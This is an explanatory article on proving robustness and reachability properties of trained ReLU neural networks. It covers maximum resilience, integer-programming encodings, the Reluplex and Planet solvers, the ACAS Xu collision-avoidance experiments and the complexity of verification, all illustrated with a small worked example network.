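# Maximum resilience and reachability analysis of feed-forward neural networks

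## What it means to verify a feed-forward network

Maximum resilience and reachability analysis are two ways to prove facts about a trained neural network. Maximum resilience is the largest input disturbance that a classifier tolerates wherever it is confident enough of its decision. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) defines this measure and computes it. Reachability analysis determines whether a network can produce a certain kind of output, such as a dangerous control command, from a given range of inputs. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (Lomuscio and Maganti, 2017) does this for a common, simple type of network. Both papers translate the network into linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, then run a general-purpose optimisation program on them.

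### The network as a function

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers in one direction. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights and adds up the products and a constant, the bias. This total is the neuron's pre-activation, and the neuron applies an activation function to it to get its output. For layer i, the pre-activations are z(i) = W(i)·x(i−1) + b(i) and the outputs are x(i) = max(0, z(i)), computed entry by entry. The function max(0, z), called the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz et al., 2023) describes it as the most common activation function in use. A ReLU is on when its pre-activation is positive and off otherwise. Verification starts after training, when the weights and biases are constants and the network is a function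 f from inputs to outputs.

The last layer usually has no ReLU. In a classifier it produces one score, or logit, per class, and the network picks the class with the highest logit. Many classifiers then apply softmax, which replaces each logit x with e^x divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, so that the results add up to 1 and can be read as probabilities. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, logits of −1, 2 and 3 become 0.0132, 0.2654 and 0.7214. The exponential function is hard for linear methods to handle, but softmax never changes the order of the scores, so verifiers can leave it out when checking which class scores highest.

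A very small network will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, one hidden layer of two ReLUs, and two classes, A and B:

- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- score of class A = 1.2
- score of class B = s = h1 + h2

Class A's score is constant because it consists only of a bias. At the reference input (0, 0), both ReLUs output zero and class A has the higher score, 1.2 against 0. Softmax would convert these scores to 0.77 and 0.23.

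An activation pattern specifies whether each ReLU in a network is on or off. For a fixed pattern, each ReLU either copies its pre-activation or outputs zero. Both operations are linear, so the network computes a single affine function, a matrix times the input plus a constant vector. The inputs that produce a given pattern satisfy one linear inequality per neuron, so they form a polyhedron. The network is therefore piecewise linear, with one affine function on each polyhedron, and these functions agree wherever two polyhedra meet.

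The number of patches can be very large. A network with n ReLUs has 2^n activation patterns, although some may never occur. Huchette and colleagues give an example in which the boundary lines of three ReLUs divide a plane into seven regions, so one of the eight patterns matches no input. The number of patches can also grow exponentially with depth. The same survey constructs a network with one input and four ReLUs per layer that divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 4^L linear pieces after L layers. With ten layers, or forty neurons, it produces more than a million pieces.

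The restriction to ReLUs excludes fewer networks than it seems to. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) points out that the larger of two numbers x and y equals max(0, x − y) + y, so ReLUs can also express the max-pooling layers of image classifiers. Convolutional layers are ordinary layers in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat. Recurrent networks are not covered, because they feed outputs back into earlier layers.

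### Queries and verdicts

A verification query is the question of whether any input in a set I produces an output in a set O. Usually O contains the undesired outputs, so the desired answer is "no". Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) pose queries in this form in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. Liu and colleagues instead require every input in the given set to produce an output in a desired set, which is equivalent when O is the complement of that desired set.

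Linear inequalities normally describe both sets. A test of whether a classifier keeps its decision near a reference input uses an I that contains all inputs within some distance r of that input, and an O that contains the outputs on which another class scores at least as high as the original one. The maximum norm measures a disturbance by the largest change in any single coordinate, so I is a box. Euclidean distance would make it a ball, which no finite list of linear inequalities describes exactly. If there are more than two classes, O is a union with one part for each rival class, and a verifier can check the parts one at a time. In the running example, I is the box where x1 and x2 both lie between −r and r, and O is the set where s ≥ 1.2.

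A verifier can report that a property holds, that it is violated, or that the answer is unknown. It is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if it settles every query given enough time. A verifier that always returned "unknown" would be sound, so soundness alone does not make a verifier useful. Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete because they replace the network with a simpler, conservative approximation. This lets them prove some properties quickly but leaves others undecided.

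The scoring rules of the annual competition for such programs reflect how users rank these failures. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct verdict of either kind earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and "unknown" or a timeout scored zero. When two verifiers disagreed, the one that returned "violated" had to prove its verdict, since it could supply a witness, which is a concrete input in I whose output lies in O. Anyone can check a witness by running the network once. A verdict of "holds" can't be checked this way because it concerns infinitely many inputs. Some witnesses are still borderline, because the computer that runs the network rounds its results, whereas many verification algorithms, as Ladner and colleagues note, assume exact real arithmetic.

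### A yes or no, a number, a set

The running example has four cases, one for each activation pattern. Each pattern occupies one wedge of the box, and s is affine on that wedge, so the largest value of s there is easy to find.

| h1 | h2 | Part of the box | s on that part | Largest s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 ≥ x2 and x1 ≥ −x2 | 2·x1 | 2r, all along the edge x1 = r |
| on | off | x2 ≥ x1 and x2 ≥ −x1 | x1 + x2 | 2r, at (r, r) |
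| off | on | x2 ≤ x1 and x2 ≤ −x1 | x1 − x2 | 2r, at (r, −r) |
| off | off | x1 ≤ x2 and x1 ≤ −x2 | 0 | 0 |

The four wedges cover the box, so the largest s in the box is 2r. Class B ties with class A when 2r = 1.2, or r = 0.6.

This calculation gives three kinds of answer. The first is a yes or no for a particular r. With r = 0.5, the score of B never exceeds 1.0, and the query has no witness. With r = 0.7, the input (0.7, 0) is a witness, giving s = 1.4. Lomuscio and Maganti's method provides this kind of answer.

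The safe radius of an input is the distance to the nearest input on which the classifier's decision changes, which is more informative than a yes-or-no answer about one radius. For (0, 0) in the maximum norm, it is 0.6. The two classes tie at (0.6, 0), and whether a tie counts as a change is a matter of convention. Elsaleh and colleagues define the radius as an infimum, the greatest lower bound of all radii at which a violation exists, so it is 0.6 under either convention. A verifier that can only answer yes or no can still approximate the safe radius. If the radius is known to lie between 0 and 1, ten queries, each at the midpoint of the remaining interval, locate it to within 0.001.

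The safe radius generally depends on the norm. Cheng and colleagues measure a disturbance by the sum of the absolute changes, which is never smaller than the largest single change. Every input that alters the decision is therefore at least 0.6 away in their measure too, and (0.6, 0) is exactly 0.6 away, so the small network has the same safe radius under both norms. A safe radius applies to only one input, but maximum resilience has to hold for all the inputs that a classifier assigns to a class with enough confidence.

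The third kind of answer is the output set, which contains every output the network produces from inputs in I. For the small network, A's score stays at 1.2 while B's takes every value from 0 to 2r. With this set for r = 0.5, one can answer any further question about the outputs from that box, such as whether s can equal 0.9 (it can), without going back to the network. A yes-or-no answer about one set O is not enough for that. The literature uses "reachability" for both problems. In Lomuscio and Maganti's paper and in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), it means the yes-or-no question. Liu and colleagues use it for methods that compute the output set or a set that is certain to contain it.

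### Why samples are not enough

Testing, the obvious alternative to verification, can refute a claim of safety with a single bad input. But however many inputs give good results, the inputs between them remain unexamined, which is why Lomuscio and Maganti call checks on test data "obviously incomplete".

Random testing can easily miss a violation, even in the small network. If r is 0.61, just beyond the safe radius, the network assigns class B to a thin strip along the right-hand edge of the box, about 0.8 per cent of its area. There is a 44 per cent chance that 100 inputs drawn at random from the box will all be class A. With r = 0.601, the strip shrinks to less than a tenth of a per cent, and even 1,000 draws miss it about as often. Testing the corners of the box would work here, because s is convex and a convex function on a box is largest at a corner. But a network with negative weights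 in the output layer can be largest inside the box, as 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x) is at x = 0. Even when testing the corners would work, there may be too many to test. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and a box in that many dimensions has about 10^236 corners.

Samples don't show how the function behaves between them. With a limit on how fast the function can change, a single sample may be enough. The score s never changes by more than twice the largest change in an input, and s is 0 at (0, 0), so s is at most 2r on the whole box. This proves that every r below 0.6 is safe. But that factor of two, called the Lipschitz constant, depends on all four affine pieces, so the difficulty moves to finding the constant. Huchette and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of search problems for which nobody knows a method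 that is always fast.

### Linear programs and integer programs

Checking every activation pattern by hand is impractical for networks with more than a few neurons. Verification instead uses optimisation tools, which are much older than neural networks and apply to many other problems.

A linear program (LP) maximises or minimises a linear objective subject to linear equations and inequalities in real-valued variables. The permitted points form a polyhedron, and on a bounded polyhedron some corner is always optimal. The simplex method therefore moves along edges from corner to better corner. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) ranks it among the most widely used tools for logistical decisions. In November 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm for LPs whose number of arithmetic steps stays polynomial however many digits the data have. Finding such an algorithm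 was one of the two big open problems of the field, according to Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Each row of the table above is a small LP. The first maximises 2·x1 subject to the two inequalities that define the wedge and the four that define the box. If only feasibility matters, the objective can be a constant, and solving the LP then shows whether all the constraints can hold at once.

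A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, is an LP in which some variables must be integers. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Approach New Speed Limit for Seminal Problem* (2024) illustrates the need for integers with a factory, which cannot make 500.7 couches. In a neural network, each unstable neuron (a ReLU that can be on for some of the inputs considered and off for others) gets a variable that is 0 or 1 to record whether it is on or off, so a single MILP covers every activation pattern. The number of cases doubles with each of these binary variables, and a hundred of them give about 10^30 cases. Elsaleh and colleagues state that verification is NP-complete for networks with piecewise-linear activations, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class NP. This does not prove that the work must double with each neuron. People often expect exponential growth in such problems because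 of a further assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is widely believed but unproven. OpenAI has released an AI-generated manuscript that argues the hypothesis is false, and according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, the experts the company asked to examine it include the scientists who proposed the hypothesis.

Dropping the integer requirement from a MILP gives an LP, called its LP relaxation. Suppose the task is to maximise 5a + 2b subject to 2a + 2b ≤ 3, where a and b are each 0 or 1. Setting both to 1 breaks the constraint, so the best choice is a = 1 and b = 0, with value 5. If a and b may take any value from 0 to 1, the optimum rises to 6, at a = 1 and b = ½. The original problem does not allow b = ½, but 6 is still an upper bound on its maximum, because the relaxation allows every choice that the original does.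 Computing this bound requires solving only one LP. How close the bound is to the true maximum depends heavily on how the modeller writes the constraints, and two formulations with exactly the same integer solutions can have very different relaxations.

Branch and bound uses such bounds to avoid checking most of the cases. In the example the relaxation leaves b at ½, so the solver splits on b. With b = 0 the best value is 5, at a = 1, which is a permitted choice. With b = 1 the relaxation gives 4.5, at a = ½, so no choice with b = 1 can beat 5, and the solver discards that branch without deciding a. On a network the splits fix ReLUs as on or off, and a branch closes as soon as a bound shows that none of its inputs can reach O. The search ends when it finds a witness or when every branch is closed. It rarely needs the exact maximum, because any upper bound on s below 1.2 is enough to verify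 class A. A few splits may be enough if the bounds are good, but if they are poor the solver can end up visiting nearly every activation pattern.

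## Before the two papers: abstraction, local linear programs and SMT solvers

The first proofs about trained networks concerned very small ones. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) studied a network with three hidden neurons that predicts the position of an industrial robot arm's tip along one axis from the angles of the arm's six joints. In the 141 simulated training examples, the tip stayed within 0.35 metres of the centre. Pulina and Tacchella wanted a guarantee that the network's predictions would also stay within that range.

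The hidden neurons applied the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that linear inequalities cannot describe exactly. Pulina and Tacchella covered the curve with a row of boxes of width p. The slope of the curve never exceeds 1/4, so a box of height p/4 can contain the curve over that width. They let each neuron output any value in the box covering its input. The result is an abstraction, a conservative approximation of the network. If the abstraction's output never leaves the safe range, the real network's output also stays within it.

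The solver HySAT searched for inputs on which the abstraction's output could leave the range. When it found some, Pulina and Tacchella ran the real network at the midpoint of those inputs. If the real network's output also left the range, they had found a violation and stopped. Otherwise, the alarm was false, and they divided p by 1.1 and tried again.

The network violated the intended range. The tightest range they could prove was ±0.575 metres, 64 per cent wider than intended, and the proof took 11 rounds and about six seconds. Greater precision took much longer. For the easy range of ±0.65 metres, HySAT needed 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and about 27 hours with p = 0.005. Retraining with the false alarms as extra data, labelled with the network's own answers, produced a network that provably stays within ±0.45 metres.

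### Searching part of the input space

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, worked with much larger image classifiers but did not seek proofs. They estimated the safe radius of an image in the maximum norm, which they call its pointwise robustness. They first wrote the problem exactly, with an either-or condition for every ReLU (on or off). To avoid searching every activation pattern, they kept only the reference image's pattern. This confines the search to a single polyhedron, where one linear program finds the nearest input that the network assigns to a rival class. To save time, they tried only the class with the second-highest score.

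Any input the linear program finds is truly misclassified, but a nearer misclassified input may lie outside the polyhedron. The estimated radius can therefore be too large but never too small. In the small network from the previous section, both ReLUs are off at the reference input (−0.1, 0). As long as both stay off, class B scores 0 and class A scores 1.2, so the linear program finds no misclassified input at any distance. The true safe radius is 0.65, reached at (0.55, 0.65), where the first ReLU outputs 1.2 and the two classes tie.

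Bastani and colleagues computed lower bounds on the share of test images that have a misclassified neighbour within 20 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel. For LeNet, a classifier of handwritten digits, their method found such neighbours for 7.15 per cent of the images, while an earlier attack algorithm found them for 1.32 per cent. For a 23-layer classifier of small colour photographs, their method found them for 61.5 per cent.

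They also found that attack algorithms are poor tools for evaluating the networks they help to train. After two rounds of retraining LeNet on the earlier algorithm's adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs that the network gets wrong), the rate measured by that algorithm fell by a quarter, from 1.32 to 0.99 per cent. The rate measured by the linear program fell only from 7.15 to 6.97 per cent, because the network had mostly learned to resist one particular attack.

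In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues search a whole region around an input by checking each of the finitely many points that a fixed set of small manipulations can reach. They then extend the analysis through the hidden layers one at a time, using the solver Z3 to ensure that robustness at a deeper layer implies robustness at the layer before it. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the method is certain to find a misclassification if one exists, and it runs on networks as large as the image classifier VGG16.

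That certainty covers only the chosen points, so a "holds" verdict extends to the whole region only if those points represent it faithfully. The method works with any activation function, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of input features, and Huang and colleagues call it prohibitive for larger images.

### Reluplex: the simplex method with ReLUs

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a logical combination of arithmetic constraints can be satisfied. It contains a SAT solver, which proposes true-or-false values that satisfy the logical part. A specialised procedure then checks whether the corresponding arithmetic constraints can be satisfied together. The either-or condition of a ReLU fits this format, but the SAT solver may have to go through every activation pattern. Before 2017, the dedicated tools could handle networks with one hidden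 layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) moved the ReLU from the logical part of the solver into the arithmetic procedure, which extends the simplex method. It uses simplex only to check whether a set of linear constraints has a solution. Each variable has a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound. Equations express some variables, called basic, in terms of the others. The current values always satisfy the equations but may violate the bounds, and the solver repairs one violation at a time. If a non-basic variable is out of bounds, the solver changes its value and recalculates the basic ones. If a basic variable is out of bounds, the solver first makes it non-basic by swapping its role with that of another variable in its equation, a step called a pivot. If no variable in the equation can change in the direction needed to reduce the violation, the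 constraints have no solution.

Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, b for the pre-activation and f for the output. It initially ignores the constraint f = max(0, b). Once all bounds hold, it looks for a pair that violates this constraint and changes either b or f to satisfy it. If this pushes other variables out of bounds, Reluplex corrects them before returning to the ReLUs.

On the small network, the query for r = 0.7 is whether class B can score at least 1.2 when x1 and x2 both lie between −0.7 and 0.7. The equations are b1 = x1 + x2, b2 = x1 − x2 and s = f1 + f2. (Reluplex also adds an auxiliary variable for each equation, which makes no difference here.) All values start at zero.

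| Step | x1 | x2 | b1 | f1 | b2 | f2 | s | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | s is below 1.2 |
| 1. Pivot s with f1, raise s to 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | f1 ≠ max(0, b1) |
| 2. Pivot b1 with x1, raise b1 to 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | x1 is above 0.7, and f2 ≠ max(0, b2) |
| 3. Pivot x1 with x2, lower x1 to 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 | f2 ≠ max(0, b2) |
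| 4. Raise f2 to 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | f1 ≠ max(0, b1) |
| 5. Pivot f1 with s, raise f1 to 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | nothing |

The input (0.7, 0.5) is a witness, and the solver found it without splitting the problem by activation pattern. If the solver had instead lowered b1 to 1.0 to match f1 in the last step, b2 would have risen to 0.4 and broken the second pair again, and repairs to each pair would have kept undoing the other for several rounds. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair. When a pair reaches five, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment, the solver splits the problem into one case with b ≤ 0 and another with b ≥ 0, and in each case the ReLU becomes an ordinary linear constraint. This lazy splitting guarantees that the search ends, because in the worst case the solver splits on every ReLU. It never splits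 on a ReLU whose pair needs fewer than five repairs.

Proving that no witness exists depends more on the bounds. When r = 0.5, b1 and b2 both lie between −1 and 1, so f1 and f2 are at most 1. The query requires s ≥ 1.2, and since f1 = s − f2, f1 must be at least 0.2. A ReLU with a positive output is on, so f1 = b1. The same argument gives f2 = b2. Adding these equations gives s = 2·x1, which is at most 1.0 and contradicts s ≥ 1.2. The solver has ruled out all four activation patterns without a split.

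Reluplex tightens bounds in this way throughout its search. In the experiments, splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often fixed all the rest. When a contradiction appears after several nested splits, the solver identifies the split that caused it and undoes everything back to that point, so it spends no time on later splits that played no part. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic for speed and checked the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots, but they acknowledge that this does not make the verdicts strictly sound.

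### The collision-avoidance experiments

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft then in development. The system takes the positions, headings and speeds of the aircraft and an intruder and returns one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looked up advisories in a table of more than two gigabytes, and this size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 networks taking up less than three megabytes could replace the table. Each network has five inputs, 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, and five outputs that score the advisories. The system follows the advisory with the lowest score.

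They checked ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and some on a single one. Seven of them show the range of results:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours for the proofs |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
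| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 8 hours |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
| If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
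| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the network repeats it or gives "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

The 35 violations in the second row were acceptable behaviour, because the networks appear to be deliberately biased towards repeating their previous advice. The violation in the last row was a real fault, which confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table already seen in simulations. Katz and colleagues expected retraining to remove it. Checking the first property took 1.5 million splits, far fewer than the 2^300 activation patterns of a single network.

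The comparison with existing solvers used two of the networks and eight simple queries, each with a witness and a four-hour time limit. Reluplex solved all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds for each. The SMT solvers Yices and MathSat solved two each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and integer programs, solved three within a second and timed out on the other five.

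This result is weaker evidence against integer programming than it looks. Katz and colleagues set M in their Gurobi encoding to "a very large positive constant", and a needlessly large M loosens the LP relaxation that Gurobi relies on. The queries also all had witnesses, so they test how fast a solver finds violations but show little about how well it proves that none exist.

Reluplex could also prove robustness around a single input without relying on sample points. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input if the decision stays the same for every change of at most δ per coordinate. They tested five inputs and five values of δ on one ACAS Xu network. Proofs for larger regions took much longer. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds with δ = 0.01 and about four hours with δ = 0.1. Repeated queries with different values of δ can also estimate the largest δ for which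 the network is robust at an input.

Katz and colleagues also defined a global version of robustness, which requires that for any two inputs that differ by at most δ, no output differs by more than ε. To check this, the solver works on two copies of the network, one for each input. This doubles the number of ReLUs, and the inputs may lie anywhere instead of in a small box. Katz and colleagues managed this proof only for small networks.

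### Ehlers's solver

In May 2017, three months after Reluplex, *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) again used a SAT solver to direct the search, but gave it much better information. The resulting solver, Planet, sets ReLUs to on or off one at a time. Before each new choice, a linear program checks whether the choices made so far can still lead to a witness. The program represents each undecided ReLU by a linear approximation that contains all its possible behaviours, so if the program has no solution, Planet can close the branch, as in branch and bound.

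Planet then records the reason for the failure, as SAT solvers do. Suppose it turns the first ReLU off in the small network with r = 0.5. Then s equals f2, which is at most 1, so class B cannot reach 1.2 whether the second ReLU is on or off. Planet adds the rule "the first ReLU is on" and never tries the alternative again. By symmetry, it adds the same rule for the second ReLU, and a last linear program rules out the remaining pattern, in which both ReLUs are on.

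Short rules like these exclude the most patterns. On a large network, though, a failure may follow dozens of choices, only a few of which matter. To find those few, Planet allows every choice to be violated by some amount and minimises the total violation. It then makes the choice with the largest violation strict again and re-solves the program, repeating this until there is no solution. At that point the strict choices alone are enough to explain the failure, so the rule includes only those.

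Planet reduces the number of linear programs in two further ways. After each choice, it passes lower and upper limits through the network to check whether other ReLUs have become fixed, which takes far less computation than solving a linear program. It also stores combinations of choices that an earlier linear program showed to be possible. Planet handles max-pooling neurons directly, whereas Reluplex would have to express them through extra ReLUs.

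Ehlers tested Planet on 500 queries about a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Yices and Gurobi were too slow to be practical until Ehlers gave them the linear approximation as extra constraints. With them, Gurobi was faster than Planet on most of the queries. Integer programming therefore did poorly in the Reluplex comparison in large part because of how the problem was formulated.

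Planet took under two minutes to prove that changing pixel brightness by up to 8 per cent, with pixels near the border fixed, cannot make a classifier of handwritten digits mistake a particular 3 for a 4. The classifier has 2^162 combinations of choices. With changes of up to 12 per cent, Planet timed out after four hours. Ehlers had simplified the digit network because, in the original LeNet, a single linear program to bound one neuron took more than 30 minutes.

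### Why the problem is hard

Long running times were unsurprising, because Katz and colleagues had argued that verification is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a verification query, Katz and colleagues offered the witness as the certificate.

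Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out a gap in this argument. The inputs are real numbers, and the proof did not show that some witness has a manageable number of digits. They instead used the activation pattern as the certificate, which needs one bit per ReLU. With the pattern fixed, a linear program decides whether a witness exists. The journal version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, also closes the original gap. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one with a manageable number of digits, so whenever a witness exists, a short one does too.

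The other half of the proof shows that a fast verifier would also solve 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses such as "X or Y or not Z", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all of them. The journal version translates such a formula into a network with one hidden layer:

- Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true.
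- For each input x, two ReLUs compute max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½). This is the distance from x to ½, and it reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is exactly 0 or 1.
- For each clause, one ReLU computes a penalty. For "X or Y or not Z" it is max(0, 1 − x − y − (1 − z)), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
- The output is the sum of the distances minus the sum of the penalties.

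With n variables, the output is at most n/2. It equals n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and no clause incurs a penalty, which means the inputs satisfy the formula. The output can therefore equal n/2 if and only if the 3SAT formula is satisfiable.

The difficult part is forcing continuous inputs to behave like true and false, and the original proof made an error in this step. For a very small number ε, Katz and colleagues required max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, believing this would keep x close to 0 or 1. But every x from 0 to 1 meets this requirement. At x = ½, for instance, the expression is 0. Katz and colleagues corrected the error in an extended version of their paper, differently from Sälzer and Lange, but did not close the gap about digits.

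NP-completeness concerns the worst case, which realistic networks might avoid, but simple restrictions on the network do not help much. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem stays NP-hard even when all weights and biases come from three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. Putting a fixed limit on the number of ReLUs makes the problem solvable in polynomial time, but only because this also limits the number of activation patterns.

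The 3SAT construction needs one input per logical variable, so it leaves open whether networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks with five, are easier. Froese, Grillo and colleagues studied this question in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025). A network with d inputs and ℓ−1 hidden layers of at most n neurons each has at most about n^((ℓ−1)·d) linear regions. For fixed d and ℓ, this number is polynomial in n, so checking every region takes polynomial time. For an ACAS Xu network, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the bound is 50^30, or about 10^51. That is still too many to check, though far fewer than the 10^90 activation patterns.

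A practical algorithm would need to keep d out of the exponent of n, with a running time such as 2^d·n². Froese and colleagues give strong evidence that no such algorithm exists, even for deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever has a positive output. They convert a graph problem into this question. Each vertex of the graph has one of k colours, and the task is to find k vertices, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another. Complexity theorists do not expect an algorithm for this problem that keeps k out of the exponent of the graph's size. The number of inputs to the resulting network grows in proportion to k, so an algorithm that kept d out of the exponent of n would yield such an algorithm for the graph problem.

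The hardness result also applies to deciding whether one zonotope contains another, a problem that engineers in robotics and control had studied for its own sake. A zonotope is the shape formed by adding line segments together. For example, three segments in a plane can add up to a hexagon. If a network has one hidden layer and no biases, the ReLUs with positive output weights define one zonotope and those with negative output weights define another. The output is positive for some input exactly when the second zonotope does not contain the first.

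Depth is a separate source of difficulty. Even with a single input, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard if the network can have any number of layers. Approximating the maximum output to within any given factor is also NP-hard.

Froese and colleagues also conclude that checking every linear region is close to the best possible method in the worst case. This conclusion assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it would be unsupported if OpenAI's manuscript against the hypothesis is correct. The evidence that d must stay in the exponent depends on a weaker assumption and could still hold.

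## Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess: the largest safe disturbance

Most robustness proofs before mid-2017 covered one input at a time. Katz and colleagues had defined a global version, but the user had to choose both of its thresholds, and its limit on how far the scores could move did not establish whether the decision changed. Cheng and colleagues, at the research institute fortiss in Munich, wanted a single number for the robustness of a whole classifier. They had self-driving cars in mind, where noise or an attacker may alter the sensor data and engineers cannot list every possible input in advance.

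### The definition

Let p_j(a) be the softmax probability that the network gives to class j at input a. The definition has two parameters, a confidence ratio α ≥ 1 and a rank k. An input a is confident for class m if p_m(a) is at least α times the probability of every other class. The maximum resilience of class m, written Φ_m, is the largest number with the following property: for every confident input a and every disturbance ε = (ε1, …, εd) with

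|ε1| + |ε2| + … + |εd| < Φ_m,

at most k − 1 other classes have a probability at a + ε that equals or exceeds that of m. The bound for the whole network, Ξ, is the smallest of the values Φ_1, …, Φ_n for its n classes.

With k = 1, no other class may become as probable as m, so the decision stays the same. Φ_m is then the smallest safe radius among the confident inputs of class m. With k = 2, one other class may become more probable than m, and m is only guaranteed to remain among the two most probable classes. Cheng and colleagues used k = 2 in all their experiments, so the distances within which the decision stays the same may be smaller than the values they report, but never larger.

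The 1-norm measures a disturbance by the sum of its absolute changes, whether they fall on one sensor or are spread over all of them. The test images used by Cheng and colleagues have 24 by 24 pixels, so a change of 0.01 in every pixel adds up to 5.76. They chose this norm for simplicity and note that an application may need another one. They also warn that such bounds do not generally cover rotation or scaling, which can change many pixels greatly while leaving a digit readable.

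The definition needs the ratio α because every classifier that outputs more than one class has inputs on the border between two classes, where the slightest disturbance changes the decision. Without this confidence threshold, the largest safe disturbance for k = 1 would be zero for every such network. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, give the same reason for the threshold in their measure, which is the lowest confidence that suffices for a fixed disturbance.

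For a given α and n classes, the winning class's probability p_m can be as low as α/(α + n − 1), because each of the n − 1 rivals may have a probability of up to p_m/α and all the probabilities add up to 1. Cheng and colleagues remark that α = 25 leaves only inputs to which the network gives a probability above 0.95. That is right for two classes, where the probability is at least 25/26, or about 0.96. For ten digits, however, the minimum is 25/34, or about 0.74, and guaranteeing 0.95 would take α = 171.

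### How the answer depends on α

The small network shows how closely Φ follows α. Let both inputs range from −1 to 1 and let k = 1, the only rank that two classes allow. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is e raised to the difference between the logits, so an input is confident for class A when 1.2 − s ≥ ln α. To reach a tie, a disturbance must raise s by at least ln α. The score s never changes by more than twice the total disturbance, so this takes at least (ln α)/2. The input (0.6 − (ln α)/2, 0) needs exactly that much, because s = 2·x1 there and the classes tie at (0.6, 0). Class B has the same value, since the input (0.6 + (ln α)/2, 0) is equally far from the tie on the other side. Hence

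Φ_A = Φ_B = Ξ = (ln α)/2.

The network tolerates a total disturbance of 0.35 for α = 2 and 0.05 for α = 1.1, and the tolerated disturbance goes to zero as α approaches 1. Class A never leads by more than 1.2, so no input is confident for A once α exceeds a limit of e^1.2, or 3.32. At that limit Φ_A is 0.6, the safe radius of the reference input (0, 0). Class B never leads by more than 0.8, so its limit is 2.23. Above its limit a class has no confident inputs, so the definition no longer restricts the disturbance for that class.

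The same reasoning gives a lower bound for any network. Write f_j(a) for the logit of class j. On each polyhedron of a ReLU network, the gap f_m − f_j is an affine function of the inputs, and per unit of total disturbance it can change by at most its largest coefficient in absolute value. Let L be the largest such rate over all polyhedra and all rivals j, which makes it the Lipschitz constant of the logit gaps in the 1-norm. At a confident input every gap is at least ln α. A disturbance of total size t lowers a gap by at most L·t, so no rival can catch up while L·t < ln α. Therefore

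Φ_m ≥ (ln α)/L.

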